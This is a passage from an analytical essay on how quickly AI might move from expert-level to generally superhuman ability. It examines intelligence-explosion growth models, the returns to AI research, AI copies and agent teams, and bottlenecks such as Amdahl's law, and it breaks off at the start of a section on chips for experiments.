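The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a stricter form in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that human-level AI would lead to AI beyond the cleverest human, and that this would lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. The first step requires people to build human-level AI by a method they can keep improving, which Aguirre thinks they have. The second depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He discussed the objection that each improvement might be smaller than the one before. But even if the thesis is true, the chain could be slow, because the thesis sets no limit on how long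 each generation takes.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from a weaker machine and ask how fast things would go. Their machine can do any remote job in research and development at a leading AI company, and it need not be superhuman at any of them. They also assume that the supply of chips stops growing, so that all further progress has to come from software: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning and scaffolding. A company can install better software immediately, while better chips require factories. The software loop is one of three that Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes. (Forethought is a research organisation that has published much of the work on this question.)

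The argument reached a much larger audience on 28 September 2026 with *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They observe that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. Since anyone with enough chips can copy an AI system, automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and this workforce would grow again as it built better successors. Years of progress might then take months or less. In the extreme case, a year of progress at the present rate would take about five weeks, according to 梦瑶 (2026) in *Hinton发了首篇RSI论文*, published by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

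The GovAI report does not claim that this will happen. According to Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, the report says that computing constraints, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. It describes its evidence as preliminary, mixed and sometimes indirect, according to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*. The list of authors shows that people who run AI research take the loop seriously, but it is not evidence of how strong the loop is. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at AI companies. Company staff see systems that academics don't, but they also have more to gain from believing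 in them.

Patel, whose doubts about training data came up earlier, changed his mind in the autumn of 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he argues that AI is unusually well suited to AI research. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or models smarter, and doesn't much care why. It can find out by trying the recipe, so much of the work can be checked. Patel also thinks many advances come from persistence and from combining ideas from neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer, the network design behind current language models, published in 2017. Others had already identified its main ingredient, attention, as a way to speed up training and carry information across long texts. Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

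Hindsight makes the example look stronger than it is. We now know which ingredients mattered, but a researcher in 2015 would have had to pick them out from many other promising ideas. However, if AI can test enough combinations, it can succeed even if most of its choices are bad.

### Once round the loop

Suppose a company hands its research over to AI in stages, starting with writing and debugging code. That is already a large part of the job, since much of AI research is essentially software engineering, as *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes. Human researchers still come up with all the ideas, but they can test them sooner.

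Next, AI runs the experiments. It starts the training runs, catches bugs before they waste computing power, stops a run once the result is clear and analyses the results. Eth and Davidson expect large savings here, partly because small experiments can often stand in for big ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

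Choosing which experiments to run is harder and requires what the AI Futures Project calls research taste. Diario TI reports that Anthropic distinguishes between carrying out an experiment that people have defined and deciding which goals are worth pursuing, and that it acknowledges having no system that can develop its own successor unaided. As long as people have to make these choices, they limit the pace of research, though less than one might think. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI does 95 per cent of the tasks, the staff can put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5 per cent.

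The experiments yield better algorithms, which let a model do the same work with less computing power, or better work with the same amount. The company can then run more AI researchers on the same chips, or cleverer ones. If the software becomes twice as efficient, for example, the company can run twice as many. These researchers then start the next round of experiments.

CSET notes that some observers regard the use of AI in research as mundane, like the change from paper to digital spreadsheets. The comparison is fair for the early stages. But spreadsheets made accountants faster without leading them to produce much better spreadsheets, whereas the AI that research produces can itself do AI research. This cycle can run without people only once AI also chooses the experiments.

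Even a closed loop may slow down, because good ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers, and four after the next doubling. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

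| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed, if the number triples | Months | Papers needed, if it rises by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers triples with each doubling, it grows faster than the staff and progress slows. If it rises by only half, the staff grows faster and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The doublings would then become infinitely fast after eight months, which is impossible, so something outside the toy model has to stop them.

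### The growth model

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply a standard model from the economics of innovation. In a simplified form, with *A* for the efficiency of AI software and *L* for the amount of research labour, it is:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. It is normally below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves. The ratio *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

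While people do the research, *L* depends on hiring. Once research is fully automated and the number of chips is fixed, *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates only if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

The table's unit of time is the length of the first doubling, and λ is set at 0.6. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

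| *r* | β | Length of the tenth doubling | Ten doublings | 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 7.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 10 | 24 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 16.7 | 102 |

Over ten doublings, the accelerating case is only a little over twice as fast as the slowing one. The length of the first doubling can matter more. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation would at once multiply the pace by somewhere between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. Ten doublings would then take this many months:

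| Initial speed-up | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 11 | 15 | 25 |
| 8 times | 2.8 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 32 times | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

A loop that slows down from a very fast start finishes in under two months, while one that accelerates from a slow start takes nearly a year. So *r* = 1 does not separate long gaps from short ones. Eth and Davidson make the same point with a simpler calculation that ignores duplicated effort. If the first doubling took a month and *r* were 0.7, AI software would still improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year, which is roughly the recent rate of improvement from software and hardware combined.

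The initial speed-up is itself a guess. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies the labour by 900. Progress speeds up by much less, because experiments also need computing power and parallel work overlaps. In their full model, faster thinking multiplies the pace of progress by 5.5 and the greater number of researchers multiplies it by 2.8, for a combined speed-up of about 15. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers ranged from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because weaker AI would already have used up some of the easy improvements.

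In their full model, *r* also has less influence over ten doublings than the table suggests. They attribute half of software progress to labour and half to computing power for experiments, which reduces the exponent on labour from 0.6 to 0.3. Ten doublings then take 8.6 units at *r* = 1.2 and 12.8 at *r* = 0.8.

Over longer distances *r* becomes decisive, as the last column of the first table shows. Davidson and Houlden count three years of recent AI progress as six years of software progress, because half of the recent progress came from software and half from better and more numerous chips. Six years at three months per doubling is 24 doublings. With λ at 0.6 and an initial speed-up of 8, those doublings would take four and a half months at *r* = 1.2, nine months at *r* = 1 and just over three years at *r* = 0.8. Whether the gap is short may therefore depend on how far above expert level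 a generally superhuman system is, and nobody has measured that distance in doublings.

*r* cannot stay above 1 forever, because there must be a limit to what software can do on given chips. Davidson and Houlden guess that this limit is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated research systems, and they assume that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. They allow for software that learns better than humans do, since the brain receives little data in a lifetime and did not evolve for research. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* on the forum LessWrong, one of them conceded that the true uncertainty about the limit is far wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

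Their simulations draw all these numbers at random from the stated ranges. About 60 per cent of the simulations compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 per cent compress at least ten years into one. They have little confidence in the specific figures, and call the model "a back-of-the-envelope calculation".

### How large is *r*?

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research workforce grew. The best data come from Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. It estimated that training efficiency for image recognition doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input between 2012 and 2022, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson list Epoch AI's central estimates for four other fields: computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1), the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (1.6)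 and solvers for Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle (3.5). Three of the five central estimates are well above 1. But Epoch AI measured research input in image recognition by counting paper authors, which gives a student's first paper the same weight as the work of a leading laboratory, and only some of these fields use the methods behind language models.

To get from image recognition to automated AI research, Davidson and Houlden make five adjustments:

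| Consideration | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes more capable models affordable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting bring further gains | 4 |
| The computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Larger hardware no longer opens up new easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Ideas become scarcer before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

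Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they matter more than the data. The first doubles the estimate, based on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the estimate would be 0.6 instead of 1.2, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and spread the probability evenly over it on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58 per cent of the probability above 1. Their finding that progress will "probably" accelerate follows from that choice of range. Eth and Davidson's best guess for fixed chips is between 0.5 and 2, so the evidence is compatible with progress either accelerating or slowing down.

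Growth may become explosive even if software research does not pass the test by itself. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model how progress in one research field helps others and how a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. These effects make the loop more robust, but much of the extra growth depends on the wider economy, which is unlikely to change within a few months.

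Another problem is that each round of the loop takes time. A better algorithm does not make the AI researchers smarter until the company has trained a new model with it, and the largest training runs take months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that economic models make runaway growth look easier than it is because they neglect this time. If each round takes a fixed time, growth can be faster than exponential but can never become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements are. For that to happen, the length of the rounds would have to approach zero.

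Eth and Davidson had proposed that developers could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next training run. If the first run took two months and each later run took three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each took nine tenths as long, they would fit into 20 months. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulations, the results hardly changed.

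The time between expert-competitive and generally superhuman AI depends more on how many rounds of improvement are needed than on whether growth becomes infinite, because surpassing the best human experts requires only a finite improvement. If AI needs four new generations to get from expert-level research to generally superhuman ability, and each takes at least two months to train, the loop takes at least eight months, whatever *r* is.

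### How the AI Futures model reaches superintelligence

The AI Futures Project uses the same loop but treats coding and research taste as separate skills. In the first stage of its model, AI reaches the Automated Coder milestone. In the second, the AI's research taste improves until it is a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, its taste goes beyond any human's and drives progress to superintelligence.

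Faster coding alone does not produce an explosion in this model. In the median case, AI speeds up coding about 32-fold by the time an Automated Coder exists (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*), but researchers still have to wait for their experiments to run. Once code is abundant, good taste in experiments is more valuable than coding skill, because a researcher who picks better experiments learns more from the same chips.

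Research taste improves with *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Better taste leads to better software, which raises effective compute, which improves taste again. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If *m* is larger than β, the difficulty of finding new ideas, this loop accelerates even without more chips or coders. The condition is the same as *r* > 1, with taste in place of extra researchers.

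With the parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the model's designers, chose for the December 2025 version, the condition held in 38 per cent of simulations. Many of the others still reached superintelligence quickly, as the tables above would suggest, because a loop can slow down and still produce a lot of progress.

The time from Automated Coder to superintelligence depends mainly on how fast taste improves, how fast ideas get harder to find and how much computing power the company adds in the meantime. The length of training runs also matters. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues began explicitly simulating the leading model's training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in their results, as one would expect from Ord's argument.

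Research taste is also the hardest of these quantities to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by not separating taste from software engineering. As a result, its model can estimate when AI will automate AI research, but not what happens afterwards. A figure for the later period requires an assumption about how far an AI's research judgement can exceed the best human's, and there are no examples to learn from.

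### From AI research to everything else

Even an accurate model of the loop would not show how long the gap is. Davidson and Houlden represent an AI's ability as a single number, its skill at AI research. A generally superhuman system also has to match the best lawyers, doctors and managers, and their model doesn't include those skills.

Patel expects that once AI automates AI research, a single year will contain so much progress that AI will "soon thereafter" be at least as good as the best human experts in every field.

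Better training methods have usually improved many skills together, which gives him some support. Davidson and Houlden point out that three years separated GPT-2, which could barely hold a conversation, from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and that another three separated GPT-3.5 from o3. If a comparable advance took one year and started from systems that already matched top experts in AI research, they would expect the result to be significantly superhuman in many broad domains. They suggest that six years of progress might take a company from 30,000 expert-level AI researchers to 30 million, each about three times as far above the top human expert as that expert is above a median one. But this estimate compares them with human experts only in AI research.

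A better reason is that automated researchers could work on learning itself. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training the first fully automated research system would take between a hundred and a million times as much computation as a human brain uses from birth to expertise. Brains show that far more efficient learning is possible. If automated researchers found a method that efficient, a system might learn a new profession on the job, as people do, without the thousands of examples and marking schemes that companies now buy from experts. But learning on the job also requires learning from little data, and a method that saves computation may not save data.

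Automated researchers would still face the problem that a top manager's work is hard to check and hard to repeat. They would have to rely on records of past projects, simulations, or early signs of success. These may be enough to train an AI to match the best human managers, each of whom learned from a single career. Nobody knows whether they are, because no one has yet used superhuman AI researchers to train an AI manager.

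The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Its median forecast, as Davidson and Houlden summarise it, has eight months between a superhuman coder and an AI researcher far beyond any human, then five more months until AI is superintelligent in every cognitive field. Davidson and Houlden estimate very roughly that the first period contains six years of progress at recent rates and the second perhaps four. Their own model gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the one in *AI 2027*. The five-month figure depends on the assumption that progress in AI research carries over to other fields at nearly full speed.

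In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) go further and expect AI that can replace human research labour to compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or months. Such progress would give AI better tools and more to learn from in every field. But it would come largely from systems that can already do research outside computer science, so it can't explain how AI first gains that ability.

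How much the loop could shorten the gap depends on how the first threshold is defined. Suppose AI matches professional translators in year 0 and the best AI researchers in year 5. The loop then takes it to expert level at most tasks six months later, and to the level of the best experts at nearly all tasks a year after that. Under Aguirre's 2024 definition, the gap begins when AI matches the translators and lasts six and a half years, the first five of which pass before the loop starts. Under the 2025 definition, the gap is only one year, because it begins when AI reaches expert level at most tasks and the loop is already running.

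## The argument from copies, speed and teamwork

According to the argument from copies, an expert-competitive system is already close to superhuman when its developer finishes it, because software has advantages that no human expert has. The argument doesn't depend on better models, whereas a company that automates its research still has to build several before it has a generally superhuman one. Aguirre lists software's advantages in a note to Keep the Future Human. Such a system does not tire, it runs faster on more computing power, and its owner can copy it along with everything it has learned. Developers can also merge networks, so that one acquires another's whole set of skills. Training a model also takes far more computation than running it, so the chips that trained the system could run many copies straight away, though far fewer if each copy has to think for a long time to reach expert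 level.

Genewein and colleagues describe how a company could use copies of a model. It could give one copy many lifetimes of simulated experience in a speciality, start thousands of copies of that specialist when demand is high, and pause them later without losing anything. Copies of one model could also pool their experience by averaging the resulting changes to their weights. But sharing experience has limits, because a system that only studies records of another agent's decisions may not learn to make good decisions itself. The weights of today's models also normally stay fixed after release, so working copies currently share mostly text.

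### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. More copies and faster chips could turn an expert-level system into a speed or collective superintelligence, but neither makes any single copy cleverer. Bostrom doubted that greater numbers could always substitute for cleverer minds. For example, an office building full of hack writers would probably not produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone.

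In the group version of the t-AGI scale, a *(t, n)-AGI* does better on most cognitive tasks than any group of *n* people working together for time *t*. A (1 month, 50)-AGI, for example, would outperform any team of fifty working for a month on most such tasks. One suggested standard for superintelligence is (1 year, 8 billion), which compares the AI with everyone alive working together for a year.

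Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence also fits this notation, with ten years for *t* and tens of thousands of experts for *n*, except that the AI must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. Tens of thousands of copies, each as good as an expert and ten times as fast, would do the same amount of work in one year. If the copies work together as well as the people would, copying and speed might therefore be enough on any task at which a single copy is already an expert, but the standard covers virtually all tasks.

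### DeepMind's case for collectives

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI, by which they mean a system at the level of the median human, to superintelligence:

| Pathway | How AI would improve | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers use more computing power, more data and larger models | Whether greater scale keeps bringing new abilities |
| New paradigms | Researchers find a different design or way of training | Nobody can predict breakthroughs |
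| Collectives | Many AI agents form a group more capable than any member | How group abilities emerge is poorly understood |
| Recursive improvement | AI speeds up AI research | Growth could explode, fizzle out or do anything in between |

AI could advance along several of these pathways at once, and progress on one may help the others. For example, more computing power lets a company run more agents.

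A research institute can solve problems that no member could solve alone, because its members divide the work and specialise. Groups of AI agents could do the same and so get round the limits of a single model, such as the amount of text it can take in at once. They might form an automated company with a central plan, or a market in which agents buy and sell work and use prices to decide what to do.

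AI might also be easier to organise than people. Human companies need layers of managers because a chief executive can speak to only a few people a day, whereas an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. The employees could all be copies of one agent with the same goal. Specialisation would also free resources for further specialists. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for food. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, would not amount to superintelligence.

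They are less sure that identical systems can gain from teamwork as different people do. The specialists in today's AI teams are often the same general model given different instructions, and most of the benefit comes from working in parallel. This weakens the comparison with human institutions. A hospital can do more than a surgeon partly because its pharmacists, nurses and radiologists know things that the surgeon doesn't. Ten thousand copies of the surgeon could perform many operations, but they would still lack a pharmacist's knowledge. Copies of a system that matched experts in all these professions could fill every post, so the comparison works best for a system that already has broad expertise.

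### What 10,000 copies are worth

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a system that matches a human expert at some job, and each copy works ten times as fast as the expert. By simple multiplication, they do the work of 100,000 experts.

But parallel workers repeat each other's efforts and wait for each other's results. If output grows only as the 0.5 power of the number of parallel workers, 10,000 copies produce 100 times as much as one copy. The exponent doesn't apply to speed, because a faster worker carries out the same steps in the same order. If the copies also work 10 times as fast, they produce 100 × 10 = 1,000 times as much as one copy at the original speed.

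The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption. Davidson and Houlden assumed 0.6 for researchers working in parallel, and 0.3 when progress also depends on a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. The result is very sensitive to the choice:

| Exponent | Output, in lone experts | Growth in copies needed to double output | Human team that would match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 2 times | 100,000 |
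| 0.6 | 2,500 | 3.2 times | 460,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 4 times | 1 million |
| 0.3 | 160 | 10 times | 22 million |

The last column accounts for people getting in each other's way too. With an exponent of 0.5, a team needs a million people to produce 1,000 times as much as one person. So diminishing returns make the copies look worse compared with lone experts but better compared with human organisations, which can hire more people but can't make them think ten times as fast.

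This assumes that the copies benefit fully from their speed, which they often would not. Davidson and Houlden expected thinking 30 times as fast to give a 5.5-fold speed-up, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5 on speed. With that exponent and one of 0.3 on the number of copies, our 10,000 copies would advance AI research about 50 times as fast as one human expert. Experiments on living organisms, economies or the weather can slow research even more because, as Genewein and colleagues note, nobody can simulate such systems precisely enough to avoid waiting for the real ones.

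The true returns may be lower than any of these exponents suggest. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam compares experimental results with the assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion, first for 100 agents and then, by extrapolation, for a billion. He finds that adding agents often solves a problem sooner but does much less to make harder problems solvable, and that this second benefit may stop growing. He admits that few experiments have tested this. An extrapolation from 100 agents to a billion deserves little trust, but the same is true of the optimistic models.

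### Mistakes that copies share

Copies can correct each other's random errors. Suppose three copies each carry out every step of a 20-step task, with 97 per cent reliability per step, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, each step becomes 99.7 per cent reliable, and the chance of completing the whole task correctly rises from about half to 95 per cent. A system that can do every part of a job, but makes too many random errors to complete it reliably, could reach expert level this way. Voting doesn't help if all three copies make the same errors.

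*Scaling Laws for Multi-Agent Systems*, a technical blog post, gives a formula for the case where *K* models each estimate a quantity and someone averages their answers:

expected squared error = bias² + σ²/*K* + *c*(*K* − 1)/*K*

The bias is the average error common to all the models, σ² is the variance of each model's answers, and *c* is the covariance between two models' answers, which measures how much they err together. As *K* grows, the error falls towards bias² + *c* but not below it. If *c* is 80 per cent of σ², even a million models remove only a fifth of the variance and none of the bias. Copies of one model share the same training and so largely the same blind spots, which means *c* is likely to be high. The post recommends teams of three to ten different agents rather than a hundred identical ones.

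When answers can be checked, one correct answer is enough, so averaging them is a poor way to use the copies. If each copy has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a proof, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 10,000 copies will find it. But the chance is zero if the proof needs an idea that no copy can have.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible limit of this kind, the *abstraction barrier*. A model trained on human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones from raw observation. They think it highly improbable that a model trained only on texts from before Newton could work out general relativity. They suggest that a collective might still become superintelligent even if the barrier held every single system near human level. That is plausible for running a company or maintaining software, where most of the work involves applying known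 ideas, but much less plausible for fundamental physics, because a group whose members can't form new concepts has no obvious source of them.

### Experiments with teams of agents

The most thorough comparison of AI teams with single agents is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google and MIT. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In the others, they answered to a coordinator, debated among themselves, or did both. Each team had at most four agents, which shared the computing budget of a single agent.

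| Task | Success of a single agent (%) | Change with the best kind of team (%) | Change with the worst kind of team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +80.8 | +57 |
| Web research | 31.8 | +9.2 | −35 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | +5.6 | −11 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | +1.7 | −19.2 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | −2.1 | −14.9 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | −39.1 | −70.0 |

The changes are relative, so the best teams at financial analysis succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time. The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3 per cent.

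Teams did well at finance because the work divides naturally. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third examined operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third did useful work. The agents' messages used up computation they needed for planning. Teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens to match a single agent's performance.

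Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. That figure is approximate, because their statistical model explains just over a third of the variation in results. The finding seems to weaken the argument from copies, since an expert-competitive system succeeds alone at much of what it does. But a team can't improve much on a test that one agent nearly passes, and none of these tests resembles a project that would lead people to set up a large organisation.

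The equal budgets matter even more, because such comparisons test whether a company should split a fixed amount of computation among several agents, whereas the argument from copies depends on adding computation. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that the outcome of these comparisons depends on what the experimenters hold constant. Teams can look much better with a larger budget. According to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, a team of agents in Anthropic's Claude Research product outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2 per cent on the company's internal test. Epoch AI attributes many such gains to teams using more tokens, so those gains don't show that teamwork itself helps.

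*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests copies more directly, because every agent in a team runs on the same model. With two fairly large open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, accuracy on reasoning tasks rose to a peak as the team grew and then dropped sharply. The drop was smaller on tasks that depended on knowledge. Teams built from small models only got worse as they grew.

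These results may not hold for models that have learned to cooperate. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for exchanging messages. Noam Brown, who works on this at OpenAI, called the behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". In September 2026 the company announced that 10,000 agents working together had solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. That many agents form about 50 million pairs, too many for every agent to talk to every other, so the group has to organise itself somehow. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would need to design such organisations carefully, much as they build companies. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he concedes that he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work too.

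The mathematical result shows that very large teams can be useful, which experiments with four agents could not have shown. Estimating an exponent from it would also require knowing how far 100 or 1,000 agents would have got. Mathematics also suits large teams unusually well because formal proofs are easy to check. Understanding AI expects larger swarms to achieve more in a given time only up to a point, and warns that they may be prone to groupthink.

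### Where copying leaves the gap

The hypothetical system described earlier ranks at or above the 90th percentile in five of eight tasks but only at the 22nd in running a year-long project. Ten thousand fast copies could translate more documents and research more case law than any human firm. By checking each other's work, they might also surpass the best individual translators, lawyers and diagnosticians. That would raise the number of tasks at the level of the best experts from two to five. The copies would still run year-long projects poorly, improving only where their failures were accidental slips that other copies could catch.

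Copying therefore lets AI do a superhuman amount of work at superhuman speed in fields where a single system is already expert, but it doesn't add expertise in new fields. Under Aguirre's 2024 definition, the gap can start once AI is expert in some subset of tasks. Copying hardly shortens that gap, because most of it is the time AI needs to become expert in everything else. Under his 2025 definition, the system is already expert at most tasks when the gap starts. Copying could then make it superhuman at many of them almost at once, if the company has enough chips, and the length of the gap would depend on the few remaining fields. The company could use the copies for AI research to develop the missing skills, but the gap would then last as long as that research takes.

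## The case for a long gap

People who expect years or decades between expert-competitive and generally superhuman AI mostly accept that AI will keep improving, but doubt that it can improve much faster than it does now. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes that it would then improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far surpassed human intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject "fast takeoff" scenarios and expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on forecasts at Epoch AI before founding a company that aims to automate all work, also find an intelligence explosion implausible, but in the podcast episode *AGI is Still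 30 Years Away* they predict explosive economic growth, with output doubling every year or two.

The mechanisms behind these views could also slow AI's progress from expert level to the level of the best experts at nearly everything, though none of the claims is exactly about that gap. Thorstad's argument concerns a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, far above the level of the best experts. Erdil and Besiroglu don't expect AGI before 2045, but AI could reach the first threshold late and still reach the second soon after. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about AI's effects, which depend on how fast people adopt it.

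### Work that stays slow

A single slow step can hold up a whole project. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out by how much in 1967, for programs that run on several processors at once. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose AI speeds up 90 per cent of AI research 20-fold and can't speed up the other 10 per cent. Work that took 100 days now takes 4.5 + 10 = 14.5 days, so research goes about 6.9 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 10 days would remain, so research could go at most 10 times as fast. Thorstad gives the same example for the parts of an algorithm and credits the point to the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues.

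| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 20 times faster | If it goes 100 times faster | If it takes no time | Shortest time for 20 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 | 10 years |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 | 2 years |
| 99% | 17 | 50 | 100 | 10 weeks |

One bottleneck is enough to slow growth, as Thorstad concludes. But if the work between the two thresholds would take 20 years at today's pace, a tenfold speed-up would still cut it to two. Amdahl's law alone would keep the gap at ten years only if half of the work could not be automated, or if the distance between the thresholds were much greater than 20 years of present progress.

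The same arithmetic applies within the software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each uses half of the computation and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the total falls by only about half. They think AI will probably help most where checking results takes few resources, and so cause growth spurts that stall once the other process limits progress. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50 per cent efficiency can at most become twice as efficient.

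The usual reply is that AI will later automate the slow steps too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this in a growth model where research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace each other. Each 1 per cent improvement in the technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. If that share starts at 10 per cent, ten doublings of the technology reduce it to 5 per cent when μ is 0.1, but to about 0.3 per cent when μ is 0.5. By Amdahl's formula, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 times in the first case and to 320 times in the second.

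So the reply depends on how fast AI will automate the last tasks, and so far there is evidence only on the earlier ones. GovAI points to the rapidly growing share of AI research that AI did in 2026. But companies presumably automate the easiest tasks first, so this is weak evidence about the final tenth, which may consist largely of deciding what to study.

Another reply comes from the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed in 1988 that people with faster machines tackle bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. If researchers still spend a tenth of each week on the slow step but do everything else 20 times as fast, they get through 0.1 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.1 times as much work. But all of the extra work is of the fast kind, such as analysing each experiment in more ways, and it helps only as far as it can make up for a shortage of the slow kind. *The Novelty Bottleneck*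 (2026) compares Gustafson's law with Amdahl's, favours Amdahl's, and argues that the truly new part of any task stays with people.

### Chips for experiments

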